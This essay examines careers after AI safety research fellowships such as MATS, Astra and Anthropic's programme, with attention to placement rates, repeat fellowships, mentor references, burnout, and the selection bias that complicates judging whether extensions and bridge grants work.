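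Introductions may well do more for these residents than for research fellows. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, Kairos and Constellation report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract five or fewer. Introducing an employer to a good programme manager might therefore fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. These numbers are anecdotal and come from organisations the two groups know, and both groups have an interest in showing that generalists are scarce, but the difference is large.

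### When the mentor's organisation hires the fellow

The clearest evidence that contacts lead to jobs comes from fellows hired where they have already worked. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows in its past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. This figure counts only jobs at Anthropic, so it excludes independent research, degrees and further fellowships. In a job posting, Anthropic says it doesn't guarantee anyone an offer, but 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received one. For the fellows who were hired, the fellowship worked as a four-month job trial, and they didn't need a bridge grant.

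Several Astra fellows took the same route. Michael Chen worked with METR during the fellowship and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, mentored Aryan Bhatt, who now runs a team there and mentors Astra fellows himself. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra and later co-founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop. Constellation chose these examples to advertise the programme, so they illustrate the route without showing how common it is. SPAR tells potential mentors that many past mentors invited participants back for more projects or hired them, but it gives no numbers.

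Many mentors can't hire their fellows, because they have no budget or their organisation has no vacancy. More MATS fellows came to see funding as an obstacle to their careers during the winter 2023-24 main phase than during the previous summer's. MATS suggested this might be partly because fewer mentors hired their fellows straight after the programme. If so, demand for bridge grants depends partly on which mentors a programme recruits. A cohort whose mentors mostly work at growing companies should need fewer grants than one whose mentors are academics or independent researchers.

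Anthropic could have hired some of these fellows without the fellowship, since it presumably picks people it might want to employ. But researchers can at least follow these fellows from their project to their job, which nobody has done for visitors to a career fair.

There is also decent evidence that employers hire people because they trust whoever recommends them. The employers and funders MATS interviewed late in 2025 gave most weight to having worked with a candidate directly or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Senior supervisors are scarce, so employers have good reason to avoid a bad hire. MATS benefits from this conclusion, since its fellowships produce such endorsements, but the 21 alumni who credited a mentor's reference also support it. The evidence is weakest for the claim that fellows get jobs because someone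 told them about a vacancy.

### Does hiring through contacts shut people out?

Kairos and Constellation say the field regularly misses promising candidates because it matches people to jobs through personal networks and improvised referrals. Someone who does good work far from Berkeley and London may never meet anyone whose opinion an employer trusts.

People usually defend mentor references by saying that a mentor who has watched someone work for three months knows far more than a CV can show, so the employer is using better information rather than doing a friend a favour. I think they're right about the information, but it only helps people who found a mentor in the first place.

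 About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made roughly 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants.

Contacts help at that stage too. MATS found that references from people at safety organisations were the best type for predicting whether mentors would rank an applicant. They were much less useful for predicting who would do well. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from the previous cohort. The 32 with such a referee averaged 7.65 out of 10 in their mentors' later evaluations, against 7.31 for the other 54. Among the 59 fellows with full data, MATS's review scores explained 18.3% of the variation in these evaluations, and adding the type of referee did not increase that figure.

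This test doesn't account for what the referees wrote, and it leaves out everyone MATS rejected. Applicants who got in without a well-placed referee were probably strong in other ways, which would make the test understate the value of such a referee. Still, 54 of the 86 fellows had no referee at a safety organisation, so people without these contacts do get in. They may also gain the most from meeting people. In summer 2023, fellows who would otherwise have worked at a safety organisation attributed more of MATS's value to their mentor, and MATS inferred that they had benefited less from the wider community.

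A mentor can also see less of a fellow's work than "three months" suggests. In winter 2023-24, the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over the main phase. That is much longer than a job interview, but about half of fellows the previous summer said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of the project. Such a mentor can judge the results but may know little about how the fellow got them.

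Mentors gave the winter fellows an average of 7.4 out of 10 for technical skill, on a scale where 5 meant an average researcher in the same area. The average is more likely high because many mentors mark generously than because MATS selects such strong fellows. One complaint in MATS's interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers in those interviews wanted a standard evaluation from mentors they know, covering research taste (the ability to pick promising questions), speed, communication and independence.

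MATS already collects mentors' scores and could give each fellow a copy to show employers. Mentors might then mark even higher, knowing that fellows and employers would read the scores, so MATS would need to print each mentor's average beside the fellow's scores.

Employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. An extension could help because mentors supervise less and can see what the fellow produces alone. It might improve a fellow's reference as well as their paper, though nobody seems to have compared references from before and after an extension.

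Two proposals would let employers consider more people. One is Talent Commons, a shared directory that Bryan Sukidi has been building at Kairos. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, organisations contribute data on applicants and participants who consent, and hiring managers can search the combined data. It is in an early pilot with MATS, Constellation and Kairos's own programmes. It could help a fellow whose mentor knows few employers, or an applicant who narrowly missed a place, but only if employers trust assessments by people they have never met.

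The other is a four-week work trial, which some employers suggested to MATS. They thought it would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would lose most of the research a fellowship produces. For a programme with 120 places, that would mean 480 to 600 candidates.

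## Tracking alumni through public profiles and placement figures

Surveys reach only the alumni who choose to reply. Christopher Clay instead went through former fellows' LinkedIn profiles by hand. He picked nine fellowships, including MATS, Pivotal and GovAI, that he thought could lead directly to a job.

Clay's dataset covers 647 people, some of whom were still in their fellowship. It includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimates that he found between a third and a half of all alumni. For MATS he found 218, at a time when the programme had about 446.

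### How often fellows take a second fellowship

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 afterwards, so 13 must have done others both before and after. The table leaves out the two smallest programmes.

| Programme | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
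| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The other two are Tarbell, a journalism fellowship with 21 profiles, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), with 12. Clay found nobody who went from either to another fellowship. The IAPS result is doubtful, because he counted nine direct moves between IAPS and GovAI but recorded only four IAPS fellows as having done any other fellowship. Some people who did both are probably missing from the IAPS count.

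ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, looks like an early step for people who do several fellowships. About twice as many of its fellows did another fellowship afterwards as had done one before, while at MATS the pattern is reversed. Fellows also tend to stay within their subject. MATS has its closest links with other technical programmes (SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA), while GovAI is most closely linked with ERA, IAPS and Talos, which all do at least some policy work.

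The overall figure of 11.1% is probably too low because it includes current participants, who haven't had a chance to do anything afterwards. Clay doesn't give their number, but if they made up a fifth of the profiles, the rate among people who had finished would be 13.9% (72 out of 518). He also thinks fellows often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles.

Another problem with MATS's low figure of 6.9% is that Clay seems to have counted only moves to a different programme, which would leave out fellows who return to MATS. On average, 10% of each MATS cohort has done MATS before, according to a reply to Clay's analysis. If so, up to 11% of individual fellows have come back (0.1 ÷ 0.9). Adding them to the 6.9% gives up to about 18%, close to ERA's rate.

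### Recycling or a longer transition?

Clay writes that this much repetition doesn't feel very efficient. All nine programmes are supposed to lead to a job, and none is meant to be much more senior than the rest. When someone takes a second place, there is also one fewer for newcomers, which matters when MATS can make an offer to only one applicant in 18.

Several readers disagreed with him. One compared repeat fellowships to student internships at several companies. Another saw a fellowship as career transition money with a mentor, which some people would need for three months and others for six. On this view, a second fellowship serves the same purpose as an extension or a bridge grant, but unlike a bridge grant it includes supervision.

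The second view seems closer to the truth. MATS routinely gives most of its fellows another six months, and it would be odd to call three more months wasteful just because another programme pays for them. But a second fellowship usually means a new application, a new mentor and a new project. That makes it a poor substitute for an extension if the fellow has a half-finished paper, but a better one if the fellow wants to change topic or has a mentor who wouldn't endorse an extension. A second fellowship would be wasteful for fellows who only need an income and would have been happy with a grant, though nobody seems to know how common they are.

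If second fellowships stand in for extensions, programmes with little extension money should send more people on to other programmes. MATS is the only one of the nine known to have run a large extension phase for several years. As expected, its rate of 6.9% is about half that of the other eight combined (63 of 447 profiles, or 14.1%).

The comparison still sets only one programme against the rest. If extension money made no difference, MATS would have the lowest rate of the seven programmes in the table about one time in seven by chance. Its prestige could also explain the result, since employers may hire its fellows sooner. GovAI, which applicants also tend to see as more senior, has a fairly low rate too. An extension can also delay a second fellowship until after Clay looked at the profile. If his count does omit MATS's returning fellows, most of the gap may not exist.

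Pivotal is a better test because it changed its policy. In 2025 it was still exploring extensions, and within about a year it was funding most fellows who applied for one. If extensions replace second fellowships, fewer than 15% of its later fellows should go on to another programme. But 15% of a cohort of 25 is only about four people, so detecting a change would take several cohorts.

### How many stay in AI safety?

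Clay also quickly estimated that 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. He put another 4.5%, or about 30 people, at frontier labs but outside their safety teams. He extracted the data partly with AI tools and judged each case by eye, without a formal definition of safety work. He describes the results as directional, meaning they are probably roughly right but not conclusive.

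The missing profiles add far more uncertainty. If Clay found a third of all alumni, and 80% of those work in safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 27% (if none of the people he missed work in safety) to 93% (if all of them do). Neither extreme is plausible, but people who have left the field have less reason to keep an AI safety fellowship on their profile. Some senior people may also have removed theirs to avoid unwanted messages.

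MATS also reports 80% for its own alumni, and Clay found the match encouraging. But the two figures are less independent than they look, because both draw on public information and will tend to miss the same people. After the 2024 survey, Kidd explained in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that the answers were incomplete, so MATS was researching where each person had ended up, which was usually public.

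Looking alumni up seems to correct one error in the surveys, an undercount of those working on AI capabilities. In the 2024 survey, 35 alumni had alignment jobs or internships for every one working on capabilities. MATS's later, longer-term career data showed 8 safety roles for every capabilities role. If 80% of alumni were in safety roles, about 10% would be in capabilities roles, compared with 1.4% in the survey.

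### What programmes count as success

Several programmes advertise a placement rate. The rates look comparable, but they cover different people and count different outcomes.

| Programme and date | Rate | Whose outcomes | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2025 | 80% | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Working on AI safety or security |
| MATS, January 2026 | 80% | All 446 fellows | A "permanent" safety job, or in some cases a research grant |
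| MATS, 2026 | 75% | Alumni from before 2026 | Working on AI alignment, transparency and security |
| Astra, April 2026 | 80% | First cohort only | Getting a full-time safety role |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Over 35% | Past cohorts | Joining Anthropic full-time to work on safety |
| LASR Labs, 2026 | 90% | Previous cohorts | Going on to work in AI safety or security |

MATS has continued to report that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, but the group this figure covers has grown. In its call for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS applied the figure only to alumni who had finished before 2025. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd applied it to all 446 fellows in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. About 170 of those fellows came from the two 2025 cohorts, so his version implies roughly 135 more people in safety work. MATS advertised the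 summer 2026 cohort with "approximately 80% of alumni" and no date limit, while a MATS mailing that year kept the limit.

The newer figure of 75% allows a rough estimate for the people who finished in 2025. If 80% of the roughly 277 earlier alumni were in safety work, and 75% of all 446 were, then about 67% of the 2025 cohorts would be. This assumes that MATS defined safety work the same way both times and that the earlier alumni haven't left the field since.

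A lower rate for recent fellows could mean that they have had less time to find jobs or that jobs have become harder to get. Kidd said in the interview that the field was growing by about 25% a year and applications to MATS by 40% to 70%, and suggested that employers' high standards and a shortage of founders might explain the difference. If he is right, rates based on early cohorts overstate the chances of someone finishing now.

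That also applies to Astra, whose 80% figure covers only its first cohort. In April 2026, a recruitment post for Constellation's programme said that these fellows had "landed" full-time safety roles. Constellation's website says that over 80% of them now work in such roles. Only the post's wording would include people who have since left those roles.

Anthropic has the strictest definition, since it counts only its own hires. It says many other fellows have gone on to safety work elsewhere but gives no number, so the total placement rate must be higher than 35%. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of an earlier version of the company's page, gives over 40% for the first cohort. The figure for all cohorts is lower, possibly because later fellows have had less time to join.

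LASR Labs is a 13-week programme in London in which teams of three or four write a paper with a supervisor. It reports the highest placement rate, 90%, but uses one of the loosest definitions. The figure appears in Nawab (2026), *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, and again in the programme's call for winter 2027. In the later call, LASR Labs adds that many alumni have continued working with their supervisors or do safety research in a PhD. It doesn't make clear whether the 90% includes them, or how many alumni it traced.

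Other programmes name alumni instead of giving a rate. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists continuing research with extended funding as an outcome, alongside jobs at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of more than 200 fellows, with their employers. Even a list this short goes out of date. It places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but her profile higher up the same page lists her as working at Microsoft.

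The placement rate for MATS's summer 2025 cohort depends heavily on what counts as a placement. That autumn, 75 of the 98 fellows were continuing into the extension. If the extension counts because it is paid safety research, the rate was at least 77% within weeks of the main phase ending, even if nobody had found a job. If it doesn't count, the rate was at most 23%. MATS was therefore right to leave recent fellows out of its 80% figure, and anyone who includes them needs to explain how they treat extensions.

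Leaving out independent research and degrees can also lower a rate sharply, as it did for the 2024 alumni survey and for the 18 fellows followed up in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*.

### What a profile can't show

People rarely say on LinkedIn that they are out of work. Kidd said in the interview that about 98% of MATS's 446 fellows were employed in some capacity, which leaves around nine without work. Yet three of the 18 fellows who answered the follow-up to the spring 2024 extension had no paid work that December. They may all have found work in the following year, but anyone relying on profiles would also miss an unemployed fellow who still lists an old job, or one who lives on savings and writes "independent researcher", as someone with a grant would.

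Part-time and unpaid safety work is just as hard to see in public profiles. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the report on the 2024 survey, quotes a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another respondent had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to build it around an idea from MATS. Their profiles would probably look like those of ordinary academics. A third was doing a project at AI Safety Camp and had just finished another introductory fellowship, both of which people tend to leave off their profiles.

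Profiles also don't show how people got their jobs. A fellow who moved from MATS to Apollo Research may have had an extension, a bridge grant, a mentor's reference or none of these. Since people usually list jobs by month, a few weeks without income between two positions may not show up.

Programmes could fill some of these gaps from their own records, starting with how many fellows already worked in safety before they arrived. BlueDot did this for 342 people who had taken its course. It found that 123 (36%) were working roughly full-time on AI safety, but 18 of those had been doing so before the course, so the increase was 105. A fellowship that recruits people already in the field could have a high placement rate without moving many people into it.

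In the discussion under the late-2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, its author suggested that a study comparing the outcomes of several training programmes over time might be worth doing. MATS could do a smaller version now. It knows which fellows had an extension and has researched where its alumni work, so it could match the two lists and publish separate placement rates for fellows with and without an extension.

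## Interviews and first-person accounts of unsupported transitions

A LinkedIn profile may show that somebody has left AI safety, but interviews and personal essays can help explain why they stopped and what they gave up to try. Most of these accounts come from people who never held a fellowship. They lack a mentor's reference and a credential that employers in the field recognise, so they probably have a harder time than the average fellow who leaves without an extension or a grant.

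No fellow whom MATS or Pivotal turned down for an extension seems to have published an account of what happened next. In a field this small, complaining in public is risky. *Uncommon career advice* relays accounts from several people who had received grants more than once but stopped applying or left the field because of bad experiences. At least one of them had drafted a post about it but didn't feel comfortable publishing it.

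### What former fellows describe

One early MATS fellow, a software engineer living in Australia, wrote frankly about the year after the fellowship. The engineer had produced little during the program, partly because it took a while to get a project, and then went home. They applied to MATS again but gave up during the trial research used for selection. By then they had realised that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, didn't suit them, but they had already accepted six months' funding for a project in that subject. They helped a collaborator with programming tasks, and around the end of 2023 they got a job with the British government's AI taskforce.

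The grant let the engineer stay in the field until a suitable job came up, but it also committed them to the wrong subject for half a year. Someone without a grant could have changed direction sooner, if their savings had lasted. The engineer had also decided in advance to leave the field if they failed to get a job and were twice turned down for funding.

One MATS alumnus complained in the 2024 survey that grants can be stressful even when the work suits the person. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* is an enthusiastic account of being free to study whatever seems most important, but it also describes how hard it was to stay motivated alone, decide when to abandon a project, and live without knowing whether another grant would follow.

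Besides the isolation and visa problems already described, *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that some fellows felt they were taking large personal and professional risks to enter the field. Some also worried about remote work and the lack of local research communities in places such as India. A fellow who goes home without an extension faces the same problems with fewer people to ask for help.

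The end of a fellowship is much easier for fellows who have a good alternative. *Fellowship experience* (2025) describes a three-month placement in interpretability, which the writer began after committing to a PhD. The writer liked the short length because they could "simply walk away" if the work went badly.

### Eighteen experienced professionals

In the largest set of interviews, from 2026, two people who were paying for their own move into AI safety spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field from other careers, and to seven organisation leaders and talent practitioners. They found most of the 18 through responses to their earlier article about how hard it was to enter the field. People who were struggling had more reason to respond, so the group probably had more trouble than most people making this move.

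The professionals had 15 years' experience on average, in fields such as law, government, technology and communications. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Only three reported getting a career transition grant or a paid fellowship.

One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with leaders, and a work trial. Another candidate reached the last interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer didn't know what they had submitted.

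One employer received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Estimates of the time a recruiter spends on each candidate ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so reading them all would take between 6 and 56 hours. Applicants also use AI to fit their CVs to the advert, and one recruiter spoke to people who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

Five people involved in hiring described screening for values with questions that reward familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate has attended or whether they know its vocabulary. Three organisations found it hard to judge credentials from elsewhere. Nine candidates didn't know what employers wanted to see.

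In an online discussion of hiring, an experienced manager wrote that he would prefer a former MATS fellow to an outsider with a business degree for a senior management job, if he knew nothing else about them. He thought he could teach the fellow to manage people, but couldn't give the outsider enough technical understanding to set priorities. He also said his team understood what doing well at MATS looks like, and might have overlooked two or three of its good hires if the person reading their CVs hadn't recognised what made them stand out. So even fellows who leave without an extension have an advantage that most of the 18 professionals lacked.

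Rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, and seven interviewees wanted better feedback. One person collected rejection letters from at least 20 organisations and found that almost half recommended BlueDot, which is little use to someone who has already taken its courses. Horizon's career accelerator invites its strongest rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and puts them on lists of promising people. MATS could do something similar for fellows who are refused an extension, and it already knows far more about them than Horizon knows about its applicants.

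### Why jobs stay open when hundreds apply

The interviewers heard that organisations received hundreds of applications and still left posts open for months. Some employers would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person.

This can make sense even when many applicants are good. Suppose a good hire would bring an employer a benefit *G*, a bad one would cost it *L*, and the employer thinks a candidate has a probability *p* of being good. Hiring is better than leaving the post empty only if

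*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If a bad hire does four times as much harm as a good hire does good, an employer needs to be more than 80% sure that a candidate is good before hiring them. With ten finalists who each have a 60% chance of being good, about six would do the job well, but the employer can't tell which six and hires nobody. A trusted reference can raise the employer's confidence in one candidate from 60% to 85% without changing that person's ability.

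The interviewers think employers give too little weight to the effects of leaving a post empty. If a vacancy also causes harm, for instance because other staff neglect their own work to cover it, and that harm is half of *G*, the required probability falls from 80% to 70%. They also point out that the field is more willing to take risks with grants than with staff. But a grant ends on a fixed date, and a bad manager can do a lot of damage before leaving. One organisation was right to be cautious about hiring, but CVs were a poor guide to which candidates it should be cautious about. In work trials, people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

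Adverts can also attract the wrong people. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of volunteering on two websites for safety organisations while doing commercial web design for income. Advisers had said these skills were needed, but Marais had not received a paid safety contract. One commenter argued that a field with a real shortage wouldn't expect months of unpaid work, and that the field should at least say it needs *highly skilled* generalists.

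Ben West, who hires for such roles, replied that this is hard to put in an advert. Adding "senior" may put off talented young people, and requiring experience in the same job rules out too many others. He can ask people he trusts, who understand his standard, to suggest candidates, but then he doesn't hire from outside his own circle. A post could therefore receive hundreds of applications and still have five or fewer *qualified* applicants, the shortage Kairos and Constellation reported for many non-research posts.

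Competition is different for research fellows. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose roughly 20-fold in three years. Kidd's figure of 40% to 70% a year would mean only a three- to fivefold increase over that time. The two figures probably cover different periods or count applications differently. By either one, more people are competing to become researchers, but employers want researchers who need little supervision, and a fellow with a half-finished first paper seldom fits that description.

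### People who left

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* is a first-person account by a former software developer who took a master's degree in international affairs in Canada, hoping to help AI researchers and policymakers understand each other. They sent a senior official regular summaries of safety research and completed a government internship. They then applied for every government post that sounded related to technology policy, including ones advertised only internally, and to every company affiliated with the International AI Safety Report that had vacancies, but got no interviews. They stopped after a year, although researchers and officials had kept telling them they sounded highly qualified.

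t14n, in *t14n's Shortform*, gave up after several years of trying to contribute as an engineer or researcher. In other fields, t14n writes, laboratory technicians and others earn a living while they improve, but AI safety has few places for "mid-skilled" people. An older account, *I'm leaving AI alignment*, comes from a researcher who left in March 2020 after a four-year attempt. They had received nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. This was before MATS existed, and the author thought people had treated them well and urged others to stay.

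None of these three people is known to have held a fellowship. The nearest thing to an account of someone leaving after a programme is second-hand, in the Generator resident's 2026 essay on how the field neglects people after they enter it. The essay describes another resident who arrived with good contacts and a firm plan to work in AI safety, burned out quickly, and moved back towards a more conventional career. That person had a desk, colleagues and help with finding work, so support doesn't always prevent people from leaving. The writer thought living among people who talked about AI at lunch, at home and in the evening had made it harder to stop working.

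### How common is burnout?

The essay cites a survey to show that burnout isn't confined to one residency. Spencer Greenberg, whose organisation Clearer Thinking ran the survey, presented the results in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Of the respondents, 59% reported some experience of burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off after work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have an anxiety or depressive disorder.

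Between 60 and 110 people answered each survey question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. The often-cited figure of about 80 people comes from the summary of the interview *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*. Even with a random sample of 60 to 110 people, the margin of error on the 59% would be 9 to 12 percentage points.

Clearer Thinking invited people who worked, or had previously worked, on AI safety and other problems, including climate change, animal welfare and global health. Respondents weren't randomly sampled, and the invitation said the survey was about psychological challenges, which probably attracted people who had experienced some. Hazell (2026), in *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, acknowledges the self-selection but still thinks the rates are high, and assumes without checking that people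 in AI safety are similar to the rest or worse off.

In a comment on Hazell's essay, Bene compared the results with surveys of early-career academics. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Bene suggested that long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain much of the distress in AI safety, and that people may prefer to blame the importance of their work because this is more flattering. Another commenter objected that academia has poor pay and too many PhDs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded.

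Bene answered that many people in AI safety don't have secure jobs either. By one estimate, safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, roughly half the projected number of research fellows for 2026. As of about 2024, 63% of all past MATS fellows had applied for money to work independently as soon as the programme ended. A fellow may need to apply for something new every few months, whereas a postdoctoral contract usually lasts a year or more.

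The comparison is fair for people between a fellowship and a first job. But Bene goes too far in suggesting that the 80% of MATS alumni who stay in the field mostly move between temporary positions, since Kidd's version of that figure mainly counts people in permanent jobs. The survey can't show whether insecurity or the subject itself causes more of the harm, because its headline results don't separate people with secure jobs from people on grants. Longer contracts would help if insecurity is the main cause, but if the subject is, a fellow with a year's extension might be no happier than one without.

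### Who bears the most risk

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes about seven months spent concentrating on applications, and advises people in the same position to start useful projects without waiting for a job or fellowship. The advice is meant only for those with a financial safety net. A fellow who saved half of the autumn 2026 MATS stipend would leave with about $5,800, less than MATS pays an extension fellow for one month. People without a safety net have to take whatever paid work they can find, so employers see less of what they could do in AI safety.

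People with dependants may be unable to take the risk even if they have savings. *Grantees how do you structure your finances and career* asks whether grants are a realistic option for someone in mid-career who wants a stable home to raise a family in. A delay of a few months between grants is unpleasant for a single person sharing a flat but may be unmanageable for a parent with a mortgage. In a comment on Marais's essay, Karen Maria Alston wrote that one of her career mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income. Alston wondered whether the field was selecting people who could withstand long periods of uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most.

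Marais thought such selection might be partly appropriate in a field that depends on a small number of donors. That may be true for founders, who will have to live with uncertain funding for years. It makes much less sense for researchers who would be on a regular salary, because being able to go six months without income reveals little about the quality of their work.

Nationality can make all of this worse. A foreign fellow may have to leave the country within 30 days, while an American with the same results could stay with a friend and keep interviewing. One of the 18 professionals said that in-person work tests lasting several days create visa and travel problems for candidates outside a few places. The fellow's home country may also be one where BlueDot can't send money. The usual advice to be flexible is least useful to a fellow who has little money, supports a family and needs a visa.

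### Can people take the skills elsewhere?

Careers advisers who recommend technical safety work accept that some people won't get a job in it, but argue that the skills are valuable in many other careers. Someone who has learned machine learning could advise policymakers, move into information security, or work as an engineer and donate part of their salary. The advisers also generally prefer that people enter through academia or software engineering instead of relying on fellowships, because those routes provide a good second option from the start.

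People can gain more than skills from a failed career switch. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes an attempt that the writer doesn't expect to regret, because after years as an adequate programmer, they enjoyed being good at something again.

The loss depends on how long the attempt lasts. A software engineer who returns to work after a ten-week fellowship has lost little, and may have a paper and better research skills. Another commenter on careers in the field was less optimistic about longer attempts, saying that a newcomer might need a year of study before a year-long project, and could then have almost no chance of resuming their old career. The old career may also have changed in the meantime. Marais began looking at AI safety partly out of concern about what AI was doing to web design.

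One rule of thumb is that short grants are like postdoctoral positions: one is normal and two are fine, but after that the person should also be applying for jobs elsewhere. This seems about right for most departing fellows, because it gives them time to finish a paper and try for a safety job before their other options get much worse. However, a fellow with no savings may need to apply elsewhere from the first week.

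### Counting the people who don't write

Seven of the 18 professionals interviewed (39%) had reached a point where continuing no longer felt sustainable. This is not a dropout rate, because the interviewers didn't recruit a representative group or separate people who had already found work from those still trying.

Personal essays also can't show how common each outcome is. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes how a former school principal got a full-time job in AI safety. *Not knowing how this ends* is by a woman who left a 20-year aviation career in September 2025 and was still looking for a job when she wrote it. Both are useful to someone considering the same move, but nobody knows how many people have similar stories. Fellows who return to engineering or go straight to a job at Anthropic may never write about it.

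The accounts are more useful for learning how transitions go wrong, for example when a grant commits someone to the wrong subject or an employer misreads a CV. A programme could then ask all its former fellows whether the same thing had happened to them. The career-switch postmortem tells readers not to rely on one person's story and to look for a survey with a meaningful sample. There doesn't seem to be such a survey of fellows who were refused an extension.

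## Does the support cause the placement?

Most fellowship programmes keep the contact details and application scores of the people they turned down. In 2026 Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked whether anyone had used these records to find out if a programme works. She audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, Astra, ERA, LASR Labs and Anthropic's fellowship. She used AI tools to extract the programmes' published claims and checked every figure against the live page.

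At least $70 million has gone into programmes of this kind, but none of the 17 had published a comparison group, whether of rejected applicants, similar people outside the programme or people chosen at random. Programmes that mentioned a counterfactual had asked participants to guess what would have happened without the programme. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began, and only one had published its full cost per outcome. AI Safety Camp, which has a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish all of it.

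Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp had a special reason to commission an assessment, because its fundraising had mostly failed. He wrote that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Better evidence may therefore exist, but fellows and smaller donors can't use it. The audit quickly prompted ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, to publish its own impact assessment. ML4Good plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

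Thomas-Walters asked about whole programmes, but the same gap exists for the support that follows them. It may be worse for extensions, because mentors know the applicants by then, which makes selection more accurate.

### How selection can imitate an effect

Suppose a cohort has 100 fellows, and a placement means a paid job, not independent research, a degree or another fellowship. Fifty fellows are strong, and 90% of them will get a placement. The other fifty each have a 50% chance. The programme gives extensions to 40 of the strong fellows and 8 of the others, but the extensions have no effect.

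Of the 48 fellows with an extension, 40 get a placement (36 strong fellows and 4 others), or 83%. Of the 52 without one, 30 do (9 strong fellows and 21 others), or 58%. The programme could truthfully advertise this 25-point difference even though its support caused none of it.

Comparing fellows with similar mentor ratings would only partly correct for selection. Suppose ratings correctly identify 80% of the strong fellows and 80% of the others, and that selectors also rely on unrecorded information. Among highly rated fellows, 88% of those with an extension and 70% of those without one would get a placement. Among the rest, the figures would be 72% and 52%. Adjusting for a fairly good rating would remove only about a quarter of the false effect.

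Now suppose employers hire 30 of the strong fellows in the last weeks of the main phase, and these fellows never apply for an extension. Fifteen of the 20 remaining strong fellows find a placement later, so the strong group still reaches a 90% placement rate. Sixteen of those 20 get an extension, as do 32 of the fellows outside the strong group.

| Who leaves the pool first | Placed, with extension | Placed, without |
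|---|---|---|
| The programme picks the strongest | 40 of 48 (83%) | 30 of 52 (58%) |
| Employers hire the strongest | 28 of 48 (58%) | 42 of 52 (81%) |

In both cases, seventy fellows get a placement and the extension does not affect how many do. In the second case the extension looks harmful, and it would still look harmful even if it raised its fellows' chances of a placement by ten percentage points.

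Both things probably happen at MATS, but nobody knows in what proportions. In 2025, alumni with and without an extension reported similar publication rates, which could mean that extensions achieve little or that the two biases hid a real benefit.

### People just above and just below the line

Other research careers offer better evidence because some funders score applicants and fund only those above a cutoff. Applicants just above the cutoff differ very little from those just below it, except that they get the money. A method called regression discontinuity compares these two groups, and if their later careers differ sharply, the money is the likely reason.

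Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, applied this method to fellowships from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research. They used all applications from 1980 to 2000, successful or not. A fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%, which implies that people without a fellowship published about five papers. An ordinary regression gave roughly the same answer, so selection doesn't seem to have distorted that estimate much.

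The result supports the idea that paying young researchers helps them publish, but the effect of a safety extension is probably a different size. Many of the refused applicants presumably stayed in a laboratory on somebody else's grant, while a safety fellow who is refused may immediately lose all paid research time. That could make the effect of support larger. But an extension is short, while a postdoctoral contract usually lasts a year or more, which could make the effect smaller.

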